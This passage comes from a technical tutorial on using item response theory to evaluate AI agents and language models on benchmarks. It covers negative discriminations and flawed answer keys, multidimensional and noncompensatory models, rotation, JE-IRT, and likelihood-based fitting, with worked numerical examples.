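Agents A and B from the previous section cross in the same way. A passes 80% of coding tasks and 20% of visual puzzles, and B does the reverse. A 2PL can fit them exactly if some discriminations are negative. For example, A can have an ability of 1.39 and B an ability of −1.39, with every difficulty at 0 and the discrimination a at 1 for coding tasks and −1 for puzzles. The model then predicts all four pass rates correctly, and its log loss is 0.50, the lowest possible value, compared with 0.69 for the Rasch model.

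But θ now measures an agent's relative strength in coding rather than its ability, and every puzzle the agent solves lowers its weighted score.

The trick also stops working when a third agent joins. Let a new agent C pass 80% of both kinds of task:

| | Coding tasks | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 20% |
| Agent B | 20% | 80% |
| Agent C | 80% | 80% |

A and C pass coding tasks equally often. If coding tasks have nonzero discrimination, positive or negative, A and C must have the same ability and would also pass puzzles equally often, which they don't. If coding tasks have zero discrimination, all three agents must pass them equally often, but B passes only 20%. So no one-dimensional 2PL can fit this table, and the same argument rules out the 3PL and 4PL.

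With equal numbers of both kinds of task, the best 2PL fit predicts that C passes 63% of each kind. It also places C halfway between A and B, although C does at least as well as both of them on every task.

### Wrong answer keys and second traits

A negative discrimination on a real benchmark means that strong agents fail the item more often than weak ones. Often the answer key is wrong, so strong agents answer correctly and the grader marks them down. *$\beta^3$-IRT* (2019), which treated classifiers as the agents, found that most items with negative discriminations had incorrect labels. When the data contained no label errors, no negative discriminations appeared.

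A sound item can produce the same pattern if it depends on a second trait. The visual puzzles in the example are sound, but they have negative discriminations because the agent that is good at coding is bad at puzzles. Truong and colleagues show that a trait that helps on some items and hurts on others can also cause this pattern, so a person has to read the item to find the reason.

Some cases fall in between. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". The prompt tested for negative stereotypes, so language models that wrote about actual birds did better than those that understood "bird" as slang for a woman.

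Truong and colleagues used negative and weak correlations between items to look for flawed items in nine benchmarks. Under the Rasch model, results on any two items should correlate positively across agents, so they flagged the 50 items per benchmark with the lowest average correlations and had experts read them. On the best benchmark, 84% of the flagged items had real flaws. That rate is hard to judge without knowing what share of all items are flawed. Among the first 100 items of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 30% were invalid, nearly all because of the grader, which on one item accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

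In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used a 4PL to search for wrong answer keys in about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 language models. They first estimated the models' abilities from items that agreed with the overall ranking, then fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls from c towards zero as ability rises, much as it would with a negative discrimination. An item's key is suspect if this falling curve fits better than the one with a ceiling of 1.

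Leaving aside items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 items the 4PL method ranked most suspect had wrong answer keys. Ranking items by their 2PL discrimination found 72.5%, and counting how many of the ten strongest language models disagreed with the key found 91.5%, only slightly less than the 4PL method. GPT-5.4 produced the reference labels by combining the judgments of several strong language models, so the test partly measures how well strong models agree with each other.

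### Rising curves of any shape

A more radical step is to drop the formula and require only that each curve never falls, as in the weaker of Myszkowski's two models. Isotonic regression can fit such a curve. If four groups of agents, from weakest to strongest, pass an item 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of the time, it pools the two equal-sized groups that are out of order and gives both 45%.

This allows odd shapes, such as a curve with a plateau in the middle, but it can't fit A and B, because the agents still have a single order.

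Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, used isotonic regression to find bad items. For each pair of items, they measured how well a rising function of one predicts the other, and then averaged over pairs. The table shows how often each method ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one:

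| Method | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU (five subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The 2PL is clearly worse only on high-school maths, and ordinary correlation does about as well as isotonic regression everywhere. The similarity between those two methods makes sense because a function of a pass-or-fail result has only two values, so allowing it to curve adds little. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method may flag too many good items when a benchmark depends strongly on several traits.

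### Repeated attempts and partial scores

If an agent has probability P of passing an item on each attempt and passes k of n independent attempts, the log-likelihood of that result is k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P), plus a constant. The chance of at least one pass in four attempts is 1 − (1 − P)⁴, which rises with P, so a more capable agent should also solve more items at least once.

The CWE-bench results of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues break this pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of its attempts, a lower share than GPT-6 Astra, but it solved 184 of the 250 items at least once, compared with Astra's 182, because Astra had fewer items that it passed on some attempts and failed on others. A beta-binomial model can allow for this without adding a second ability. It lets an agent's chance of passing vary around the one-dimensional model's prediction, with a separate spread for each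 agent.

For partial scores, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models*, model the logit of the score Y directly:

$$\text{logit}(Y) \sim \mathcal{N}(a\theta - b,\; \sigma^2)$$

Here σ is the item's scoring noise. The formula suits measures such as the overlap between a machine translation and a reference translation. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so the analyst has to move it slightly inwards first.

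### Whether the extra parameters improve predictions

Zhou and colleagues trained on 60% of their results, used 20% to decide when to stop training and tested predictions on the remaining 20%. These are the shares of held-out results that each model predicted correctly:

| Fitting method | Rasch (1PL) | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSN-IRT | 79.5% | 75.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| Maximum likelihood | 72.2% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

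The extra parameters made almost no difference, except that the 2PL did worse under PSN-IRT. The fitting method mattered much more. With 12 agents, each item had only about seven training results, which is very few for estimating four parameters. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to fit richer models to a dozen agents, but only weak evidence against those models in general.

Choosing items only for their high discrimination can also be a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 400 or 1,000 most discriminating items, the stronger language models all got nearly the same score. A highly discriminating item separates only agents whose abilities are near its difficulty, and these items mostly separated weak models from strong ones. Selecting items by Fisher information, which takes the agents' abilities into account, avoided this problem.

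### What IRT adds when the ranking stays the same

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted Rasch models to results from HELM, Stanford's collection of language model benchmarks. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, the Rasch abilities had a correlation of 0.99 with the average scores and gave the same ranking. A Rasch fit always keeps that ranking when all agents answer the same questions, so the identical ranking isn't evidence for the model. The correlation shows only that the relationship between the abilities and these averages is nearly linear.

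The Rasch model becomes useful when agents answer different questions, because it accounts for how hard each agent's questions were. The full paper (2025) reports that Rasch scores predict results on new questions much better than average scores do.

Known difficulties also reduce the number of questions a test needs, since the software can pick questions near an agent's estimated level. The Stanford team tried this on Civil Comments with Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out when estimating the difficulties. Over the first 200 questions, this method gave estimates closer to the ability computed from all the questions than random selection did.

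The logit scale is also more informative than an average score near 0% and 100%. On items of equal difficulty, going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75 logits, while going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20. Both count as five points in an average score, although the first halves the number of failures.

The Stanford fits covered 22 datasets, 183 language models and over 78,000 questions. They gave a held-out pass a higher predicted chance of success than a held-out failure 83% of the time (85% on the training data). The model therefore predicts well, but this doesn't show that one ability is enough, because a forecast that used only item difficulty and treated all agents alike would already rank most passes on easy items above most failures on hard ones.

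## How does a model with several abilities work?

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each agent several abilities and each item a weight, or loading, on each ability. The ranking of agents on an item depends on that item's mix of abilities, so agent A can rank higher on one item and agent B on another. But the analyst has to decide how the abilities combine and what each one means.

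### The formula

With K abilities, an agent's ability is a list of numbers, or vector, θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K). An item has a vector of loadings a = (a₁, …, a_K) and an intercept d:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(a\cdot\theta + d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + \dots + a_K\theta_K + d)}}$$

The product a·θ is the sum of each ability times the item's loading on it. The intercept d is the log-odds of a pass for an agent with zero on every ability, so easier items have higher intercepts. With one ability, the model is the 2PL with d = −ab, because a(θ − b) = aθ − ab.

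Two abilities are enough for agents A, B and C, whose results no one-dimensional model could fit. Let coding tasks have loadings (1, 0), visual puzzles have loadings (0, 1), and both have an intercept of 0:

| | Abilities | Coding tasks | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (1.39, −1.39) | 80% | 20% |
| Agent B | (−1.39, 1.39) | 20% | 80% |
| Agent C | (1.39, 1.39) | 80% | 80% |

Every prediction is exact, but this is no evidence for the model, because two abilities can fit any table with two kinds of item if each ability matches one column. If the table gains a third kind of item, such as writing a program from a diagram, two loadings and an intercept can still reproduce any three agents' pass rates on it. A fourth agent's pass rate on the new items is the first real test, because its two abilities are already known from the coding tasks and puzzles.

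### Difficulty with several abilities

An agent has a 50% chance of passing an item with loadings (1, 1) and d = −1 whenever θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The profiles (2, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 2) all meet this condition, as does every other point on the straight line through them, so no single ability level can serve as the item's difficulty. With three abilities, the 50% points form a plane.

Reckase (1989), in *The Interpretation and Application of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, describes difficulty by a distance and a direction instead. He measures from the origin, where every ability is zero, to the nearest point on the 50% line:

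$$\text{MDISC} = \sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_K^2}, \qquad D = \frac{-d}{\text{MDISC}}, \qquad \cos\alpha_k = \frac{a_k}{\text{MDISC}}$$

MDISC is the item's overall discrimination, D is the distance, and α_k is the angle between the item's direction and axis k. For the item above, MDISC is 1.41 and D is 0.71. Its direction is 45 degrees from both axes, and the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5).

Items with the same D can be hard for different agents. An item with loadings (1.41, 0) and d = −1 has the same MDISC and D as the first item, but it depends only on the first ability. An agent with profile (2, −1) passes it 86% of the time and an agent with profile (−1, 2) passes it 8% of the time, although both pass the first item 50% of the time.

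The direction also determines what an item can measure. *The discriminating power of items that measure more than one dimension* (Reckase and McKinley, 1991) extended Fisher information, which measures how much a result narrows down an ability, to items of this type. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the item with loadings (1, 1) gives information of 0.5 along its own direction and 0.25 along either axis. It gives none along the 50% line, so items with these loadings cannot distinguish abilities of (2, −1) from abilities of (0.5, 0.5), however many are used.

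A benchmark whose items all have loadings (1, 1) is therefore one-dimensional, even though each item draws on two abilities, because only the sum of those abilities affects the results. Separate coding and puzzle items would also produce one-dimensional data if every agent's puzzle ability equalled its coding ability. Reckase points out that the number of dimensions in a response matrix depends on both the items and the test-takers.

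### Sums and products of abilities

The MIRT formula is compensatory, which means that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A noncompensatory model gives each ability its own threshold and multiplies the chances:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_k(\theta_k - b_k)}}$$

The two forms treat uneven profiles differently. In this comparison, the product model has discriminations of 1 and thresholds of zero:

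| Profile | Sum, loadings (1, 1), d = −1 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 50% | 0.88 × 0.27 = 24% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.62 × 0.62 = 39% |

In the product model, an agent's chance of passing can't exceed its chance on its weakest ability. If the first ability in the profile (2, −1) rose without limit, the sum model's prediction would approach 100%, but the product model's would approach only 27%. For an agent that is already very strong in one ability, the item measures only the other.

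*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A student needs to handle both fractions and equations, and skill at one can't replace skill at the other. The paper associates the product form with tasks that need both of two skills, and the sum form with tasks where either skill is enough.

The product form suits agent tasks with several necessary stages. On CWE-bench, skill at repairing security flaws doesn't help an agent that can't find them. Long tasks are especially hard under this form, since an agent with a 90% chance on each of ten required skills passes only about 35% of the time. The sum form suits tasks with more than one route to the answer. An agent might solve a counting problem by reasoning or by writing a program that lists every case, and might answer a factual question from memory or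 by searching.

Many tasks fall in between. An agent that is poor at spotting flaws may partly make up for it by running many tests. The sum form is only loosely an "or". If either skill alone were enough, and each succeeded with the chances in the table, an agent with the profile (2, −1) would pass 91% of the time and one with (0.5, 0.5) would pass 86%. A strict "or" therefore gives the uneven profile the better chance, whereas the product favours the even one and the sum treats them alike.

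Choosing the wrong form causes the largest errors for agents with uneven skills. Tamano and colleagues simulated a million learners on 120 problems, 100 of which needed two skills in the product form, and then fitted the sum form. For learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the sum form underestimated the stronger skill by about 0.4 standard deviations. The error was about 0.05 for learners in the top quarter on both skills, and learners near the average were overestimated by about 0.1. The sum form would therefore give an agent like A too low a coding score from tasks that need both coding and puzzle skills.

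Overall fit may not show that a compensatory model is wrong for the data. Tamano and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which compensatory and noncompensatory models fitted noncompensatory data about equally well on average, especially when the skills were correlated. An analyst can choose between them by checking their predictions for the agents with the most uneven skill profiles, where the predictions differ most.

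The sum form is much more common, partly because it is easier to fit. It needs K loadings and one intercept per item, while the product form needs K discriminations and K thresholds. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) tried the product form on a physics test, but the fits did not converge. Some researchers still use the product form where they think one skill can't make up for another. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026), for example, uses it to model skills that change over time.

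### Exploratory and confirmatory models

An exploratory model estimates all the loadings from the response matrix, along with the abilities. The analyst chooses only the number of abilities and interprets them afterwards. In a confirmatory model, the analyst decides in advance which abilities each item needs and records this in a table called a Q-matrix:

| Item | Coding | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
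| Fix a bug in a program | 1 | 0 |
| Complete a visual pattern | 0 | 1 |
| Write a program that completes visual patterns | 1 | 1 |

A 0 sets the loading to zero, and a 1 lets the model estimate it. If every item has a single 1, the test has what psychometricians call simple structure.

In *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003) argue for starting from the content of the items and warn that statistical searches can mislead. Cluster analysis always produces clusters, even from one-dimensional data, and ordinary factor analysis of pass-or-fail results can group items by difficulty instead of by skill.

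Expert judgement about which abilities a test measures can be hard to confirm. Two experienced reviewers read a 35-item mathematics test for ninth-graders in Alberta, Canada, and judged that every item needed general mathematical ability and that six also needed spatial ability. In the answers of 6,000 students, five of those six items tended to cluster together, but the six never formed a group of their own. An index of departure from one dimension came to 0.13, where values below 0.10 count as one-dimensional and values above 1 as strongly multidimensional. The reviewers may still have been right, since an ability that affects only six items is hard to detect.

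### Skills that an agent has or lacks

Cognitive diagnosis models also use a Q-matrix, but they usually assume an agent either has a skill or lacks it. In the DINA model, an agent with all the skills an item requires passes with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Any other agent passes with probability g, the chance of a correct guess.

DINA can fit A, B and C exactly if A has the coding skill, B has the puzzle skill, C has both, and s and g are both 0.2. But with those values it can't fit an agent that passes 50% of the coding tasks, because it predicts either 80% or 20%. DINA is also strictly noncompensatory, since an agent that lacks one required skill does no better than one that lacks them all. A more general version, G-DINA, relaxes this by giving each combination of the required skills its own pass rate.

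The yes-or-no answers are easy to read, but the number of possible profiles doubles with each skill. Two skills allow four profiles, and 35 skills allow about 34 billion.

### One general ability and several specific ones

In a bifactor model, each item loads on a general ability that all items share and on exactly one specific ability. This model suits benchmarks where some agents are better at nearly everything but also have particular strengths. In the example, C could have a general ability of 1.39 and no specific strengths, while A and B could have general abilities of 0 and opposite specific abilities in coding and puzzles.

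Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, adapted this design for language models. They kept the general ability but let every item load on several other abilities, with loadings learned from the data:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\theta_g + K\cdot\theta - \delta)\big)$$

Here θ_g is the general ability, K holds the item's loadings on the other abilities, α is its discrimination and δ its difficulty.

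The response matrix alone doesn't determine how to split an agent's strength between general and specific abilities. C could equally have a general ability of 0 and specific abilities of 1.39 in both coding and puzzles, and every prediction would be the same. Krumdick and colleagues add a term to the fitting objective that rewards predicting results from the general ability alone, which favours the first description of C.

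### Rotation

Even without a general ability, the same predictions can come from different sets of abilities. Suppose we replace coding and puzzle ability with two other quantities. One is overall ability, their sum divided by √2. The other is the agent's leaning towards coding, their difference divided by √2. The loadings have to change to match:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.39 & -1.39 \\ -1.39 & 1.39 \\ 1.39 & 1.39 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.96 \\ 0 & -1.96 \\ 1.96 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

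On each side, the rows of the first matrix are agents A, B and C, and the columns of the second are coding tasks and puzzles. Both products give the same logits, up to rounding. For agent A on coding tasks, the left side gives 1.39 × 1 = 1.39 and the right side gives 1.96 × 0.71 ≈ 1.39.

On the left, the agents have two separate skills. On the right, they have a general ability and a leaning, and A and B have the same general ability. No amount of data can show which description is correct, because they agree on every prediction. More generally, if Θ is the matrix of abilities and Λ the matrix of loadings, then for any invertible matrix M,

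$$\Theta\Lambda = (\Theta M)(M^{-1}\Lambda)$$

Psychometricians call this freedom rotation, although M can also stretch or skew the axes. If a researcher fits an exploratory model and names its second ability "reasoning", the results alone therefore can't confirm that interpretation. Reckase sets the axes at right angles for mathematical convenience and notes that the abilities in which people actually differ may run in other directions.

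Some findings, including the predictions and the number of abilities needed, don't depend on the choice of axes. If the axes are only rotated, the angles between items also stay the same. In the example, coding tasks and puzzles are at right angles in both descriptions.

A Q-matrix, a table of which abilities each task may load on, can fix the axes. If coding tasks may load only on the first ability and puzzles only on the second, the description on the right is ruled out. The abilities then have clear names, but whoever filled in the table chose them.

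### The link to matrix factorisation

MIRT models the agents-by-items matrix of logits as ΘΛ plus one intercept for each item. Logistic matrix factorisation, a technique from recommender systems, uses the same equation to predict, for example, whether a user will like a film, with users as rows and films as columns. The two differ mainly in purpose. Recommender systems are built to predict the empty cells well, while psychometricians also want to interpret the abilities and know how precise the estimates are.

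The matrix form can also be used to count the abilities needed. Subtracting one agent's logits from the others' removes the intercepts. After subtracting C's logits, A's row is (0, −2.77) and B's is (−2.77, 0). These rows aren't multiples of each other, as they would be with one ability, so the table needs two. With real data, chance makes nearly every row differ a little, and the analyst has to judge which differences are large enough to matter.

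### JE-IRT

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, place language models and questions in one shared space. In their design, JE-IRT, each language model M and each question Q is an arrow from the origin. The direction of a question's arrow represents what the question is about, and its length represents how hard it is:

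$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\left(\frac{E_Q\cdot E_M}{\lVert E_Q\rVert} - \lVert E_Q\rVert\right)$$

The first term is how far the language model's arrow extends in the question's direction, and the second is the length of the question's arrow. Suppose the arrows for coding questions point along the first axis, those for puzzles point along the second, and all of them have length 0.5. If Agent A passes 80% of the coding questions and 20% of the puzzles, its arrow would be (1.89, −0.89).

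This design is MIRT with Reckase's distance and direction built in. The loadings are the question's direction, and the intercept is minus its length, so MDISC is always 1 and D is the length. No question can therefore be more discriminating overall than another. Because a length can't be negative, an agent at the origin never has more than a 50% chance on any question.

Ordinary MIRT estimates an item's parameters only from its results. JE-IRT calculates a question's arrow from its text, using an existing language encoder followed by a small trained network. It can therefore predict results on questions that no language model has attempted.

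Yao and colleagues used results from 112 language models on 10 benchmarks. To show that one ability isn't enough, they first fitted a 2PL and found many items with discriminations near or below zero. On 1,275 of 3,000 questions, the 2PL predicted nearly the same outcome for every language model, although the real results were unanimous on only 80. (The paper gives 1,275 of 3,000 as 49%, but it is 42.5%.) They also found that stronger language models often failed questions that weaker ones passed, and concluded that no single order exists. Those reversals aren't enough to show this, because chance produces many of them even when the Rasch model is exactly right.

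JE-IRT predicted about 75% of held-out results correctly with 256 dimensions. With 16 dimensions and the better of two text encoders, it matched EmbedLLM, an earlier method inspired by matrix factorisation that uses about 250 dimensions. Accuracy is hard to compare across benchmarks because pass rates differ. JE-IRT was right 97% of the time on ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, but the language models passed only about 3% of those items, so always predicting failure would do about as well.

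The number of dimensions in such a model isn't a count of skills. Yao and colleagues say that the structure needed for prediction is "effectively low-dimensional". They also report that the language models' arrows spread over more directions as the space gets larger, and they take this as evidence of many different abilities. The spread could also come from directions that the data barely constrain.

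A harder test is to leave out a whole benchmark during training and then predict its results:

| Benchmark | Trained on all ten | Trained without this one |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| MathQA (maths) | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68.4% | 46.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.0% | 26.7% |

On PIQA, reversing every prediction would have given 73.3%. The drop tended to be smaller on benchmarks whose average direction was close to that of the others, but MMLU's direction was close and the drop was still 22 points. JE-IRT can therefore handle new questions of a familiar kind, but its predictions for a new kind of test may be worse than guessing.

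Adding a new language model is easier, because only its arrow has to be estimated. In tests with ten left-out language models, training on 10% of the usual data gave an accuracy within about half a percentage point of that from full training.

Rotation doesn't undermine JE-IRT's main interpretations, since turning all the arrows together changes neither the arrows' lengths nor the angles between them. The lengths reflect difficulty. About 75% of the time, a question that a language model failed had a longer arrow than one it passed. Yao and colleagues also sorted the MMLU questions by direction into 57 clusters, which agreed only moderately with the benchmark's 57 subjects. The researchers suggest that a language model may need different abilities for questions in the same subject. Errors in the estimated directions would also weaken the agreement.

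### A model with 35 mathematical abilities

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, took the confirmatory approach and named the abilities in advance. A language model listed the abilities needed for each item in three mathematics benchmarks. Experts helped to organise these into 35 abilities, made up of 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or probability, and 13 thinking skills, such as diagnosing errors. A language model then filled in the Q-matrix, and experts checked a random 10% of its work.

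The model calculates a number for each ability k:

$$x_k = q_k\, a\,(\theta_k - b_k)$$

Here q_k is the Q-matrix entry, a is the item's discrimination, and the abilities θ_k and difficulties b_k lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns the 35 numbers into a chance of passing. Its weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers that chance. The network learns how the abilities combine, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between a sum and a product.

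Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to the results of 41 language models. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimates had a rank correlation above 0.7 with accuracy on the matching items in at least two benchmarks. This is a weak test because the estimates and the accuracies come from the same results.

A better test compares estimates from different benchmarks. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in all three benchmarks, and for 14 of these the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.66. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that the abilities are distinct. The 41 language models range from very small ones to GPT-5.1, and a general difference in strength would produce similar correlations. If algebra is a separate ability, its estimates from two benchmarks should correlate more with each other than with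 the estimates for geometry.

The Q-matrix also has gaps. Six abilities have three items or fewer in each benchmark, and two of them, constructing a procedure and carrying one out, have none. Mathematics problems usually involve carrying out several steps, so the labelling is probably wrong. At the other extreme, "synthesis and evaluation" applies to about 60% of the items. The data can therefore inform fewer than the model's 35 abilities.

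For a given language model, the predictions for unseen items ranked a random pass above a random failure 80% to 89% of the time when the items came from the same benchmark, and 77% to 86% of the time when they came from another benchmark. The one-ability IRT model that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison scored 50%, no better than chance.

But the one-ability model could not have won this comparison. Nobody knows the difficulty of an unseen item in advance, so every new item was given the same difficulty and discrimination. A one-ability model then predicts the same chance of passing for all of them and can't rank them. The 35-ability model can still make different predictions for items with different Q-matrix entries. If calculus items are harder for every language model, for example, it can use the calculus label to predict more failures without any information about an agent's particular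 strengths.

The result shows that the labels help to predict which items are hard, but not that a model needs 35 abilities per agent, or even two. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has one ability per agent and predicts each item's difficulty from the same labels.

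## How are these models fitted to pass and fail data?

Analysts usually fit an item response model in six steps:

1. Choose a model, such as the Rasch model or MIRT with two abilities.
2. Fix the origin, unit and rotation of the abilities, which the results can't determine.
3. Choose priors, which describe how plausible each parameter value is before anyone looks at the results.
4. Estimate the parameters.
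5. Check that the fitted model reproduces the patterns in the data.
6. Repeat with other numbers of abilities, and compare the predictions on results that the fit didn't use.

### The likelihood of a response matrix

Write $y_{ij}$ for agent i's result on item j, $p_{ij}$ for the predicted chance of a pass, and Ω for the set of cells that contain a result. Under local independence, the log-likelihood of the matrix is

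$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\Big[y_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\Big], \qquad p_{ij} = \sigma(a_j\cdot\theta_i + d_j)$$

Empty cells are simply left out of the sum. The slopes are sums of residuals:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_j (y_{ij}-p_{ij})\,a_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j} = \sum_i (y_{ij}-p_{ij})\,\theta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d_j} = \sum_i (y_{ij}-p_{ij})$$

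The loadings weight the residuals in the first formula, so an unexpected pass on a pure coding task raises an agent's estimated coding ability without changing its estimated puzzle ability.

Suppose agent A passes a coding task and fails a visual puzzle, B does the reverse, and C passes both. The coding task loads only on the first ability and the puzzle only on the second. If both loadings start at 1 and every other parameter starts at 0, every prediction is 50%, so the residual is +0.5 for each pass and −0.5 for each fail.

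A gradient step of size 1 moves A's abilities to (0.5, −0.5). The residuals on the coding task add up to 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so its intercept rises to 0.5, and so does the puzzle's. The loadings stay at 1 because their gradients are multiplied by the abilities, which were zero before the step.

| | Coding task | Visual puzzle | Abilities after one step | New predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
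| Agent A | 1 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 73%, 50% |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 50%, 73% |
| Agent C | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 73%, 73% |

The probability of the whole matrix rises from 1.6% to 7.1%. In a Rasch model, A's two residuals would cancel, and its ability would stay at 0.

Agent A has passed every coding task it attempted, so more steps would keep raising the likelihood by pushing its estimated coding ability toward infinity, without reaching a maximum. Six results are far too few, but larger matrices also contain perfect and zero scores, which are one reason to use priors.

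### Origin, unit and rotation

In the Rasch model, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty does not change any prediction, so the scale has no fixed origin. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists three ways to fix it: set the average ability (or difficulty) to zero, set one parameter to zero, or use priors centred on zero. One condition is enough, but the example code for gradient ascent sets both averages to zero. This forces an average agent to have a 50% chance of passing an average item, which would distort the fit on an easy benchmark.

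The 2PL also needs a unit, because doubling every ability and halving every discrimination changes nothing. Analysts usually set the standard deviation of the abilities to 1. With several abilities, the axes can turn as well. An analyst can settle all of this with K(K+1) conditions:

- Each ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (2K conditions).
- No two abilities correlate (K(K−1)/2 conditions).
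- Certain loadings are zero (another K(K−1)/2 conditions).

A model with two abilities needs six conditions, one of which sets a loading to zero. Mirror-image solutions remain possible, since reversing the sign of an ability and all its loadings gives the same predictions.

N agents have NK abilities, and J items have K loadings and one intercept each, so the number of free parameters is

$$NK + J(K+1) - K(K+1)$$

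With 100 agents, 34,000 items and two abilities, the model has 200 + 102,000 − 6 = 102,194 free parameters. A complete matrix would have 3.4 million results, or about 33 per parameter. But each item's three parameters are estimated from only 100 results, compared with 34,000 for each agent's two abilities. Adding items doesn't increase the number of results per item.

### Priors and items that every agent passes

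A common prior for abilities is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and difficulties often get a somewhat wider one. Analysts often use a normal prior for the logarithm of the discrimination, ln a. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this prior places 95% of discriminations between about 0.4 and 2.7. It also rules out negative discriminations, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key, so it is a poor choice for anyone looking for such errors.

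The simplest way to use priors is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which adds the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood and maximises the sum. With normal priors centred on zero, the added term penalises each parameter in proportion to its square, so MAP estimates lie closer to zero than maximum-likelihood estimates.

If every agent passes an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's difficulty falls, so no finite difficulty maximizes it. A prior makes the estimate finite, but the results show only that the item is very easy for these agents, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For example, if 100 agents with an ability of 0 all pass an item in a Rasch model, the estimated difficulty is −3.4 with a prior standard deviation of 1 and −4.5 with a prior standard deviation of 2.

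The same problem occurs, with the sign reversed, when every agent fails an item. An item with the same result for every agent provides almost no information about how the agents differ, so analysts can drop it from the fit. But they should keep the unsolved items on file, because a stronger agent may pass some of them. Analysts can't drop an agent that passes every item, and its estimate is best read as a lower limit on its ability.

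### Joint and conditional likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood estimates the abilities and item parameters together, as in the gradient step above. It works for every model in the family and is easy to program. Quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS speed it up by estimating the curvature of the likelihood from recent gradients.

Its weakness is that each new agent adds another ability to estimate. If the number of items stays fixed, the difficulty estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they don't converge to the true values however many agents take the test.

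Joint maximum likelihood overestimates the differences between item difficulties, as a Rasch test with two items shows. Suppose item 2 is 1 logit harder than item 1. Among agents that pass exactly one of them, 73% pass item 1. Joint maximum likelihood estimates these agents' ability as halfway between the two difficulties, so their predicted pass rate on item 1 depends on only half the difference. To predict 73%, the estimated difference must be 2 logits, twice the true value. With J items, the estimated differences are too large by a factor of about J/(J−1), so the error is only about 1% for 100 items.

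Truong and Koyejo therefore consider the method adequate for benchmarks with more than 100 items. Having that many items limits the error in the difficulty estimates, but AI data often have many items and few agents. Agents and items play symmetrical roles in the Rasch formula, so a fit to 12 agents would exaggerate the differences between agents by about 9% (a factor of 12/11), without changing their ranking.

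Conditional maximum likelihood removes the abilities from the calculation by taking each agent's number of passes as given. In the two-item test, the chance that an agent with one pass got it on item 1 is

$$\frac{e^{-b_1}}{e^{-b_1}+e^{-b_2}}$$

The agent's ability cancels out, and setting the expression to 73% gives the correct difference of 1 logit. On a longer test, the denominator has one term for every way of reaching the same total. An agent can pass 125 of 250 items in about 10⁷⁴ ways, but recursive formulas can add up the terms without listing them.

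This method gives consistent estimates of difficulty without assuming how abilities are distributed. But it works only for the Rasch model, where the number of passes contains all the information about ability. The analyst also has to estimate the abilities afterwards in a separate step.

### Marginal likelihood and the EM algorithm

Marginal maximum likelihood treats the agents as random draws from a population, usually with normally distributed abilities, and averages over the abilities each agent might have:

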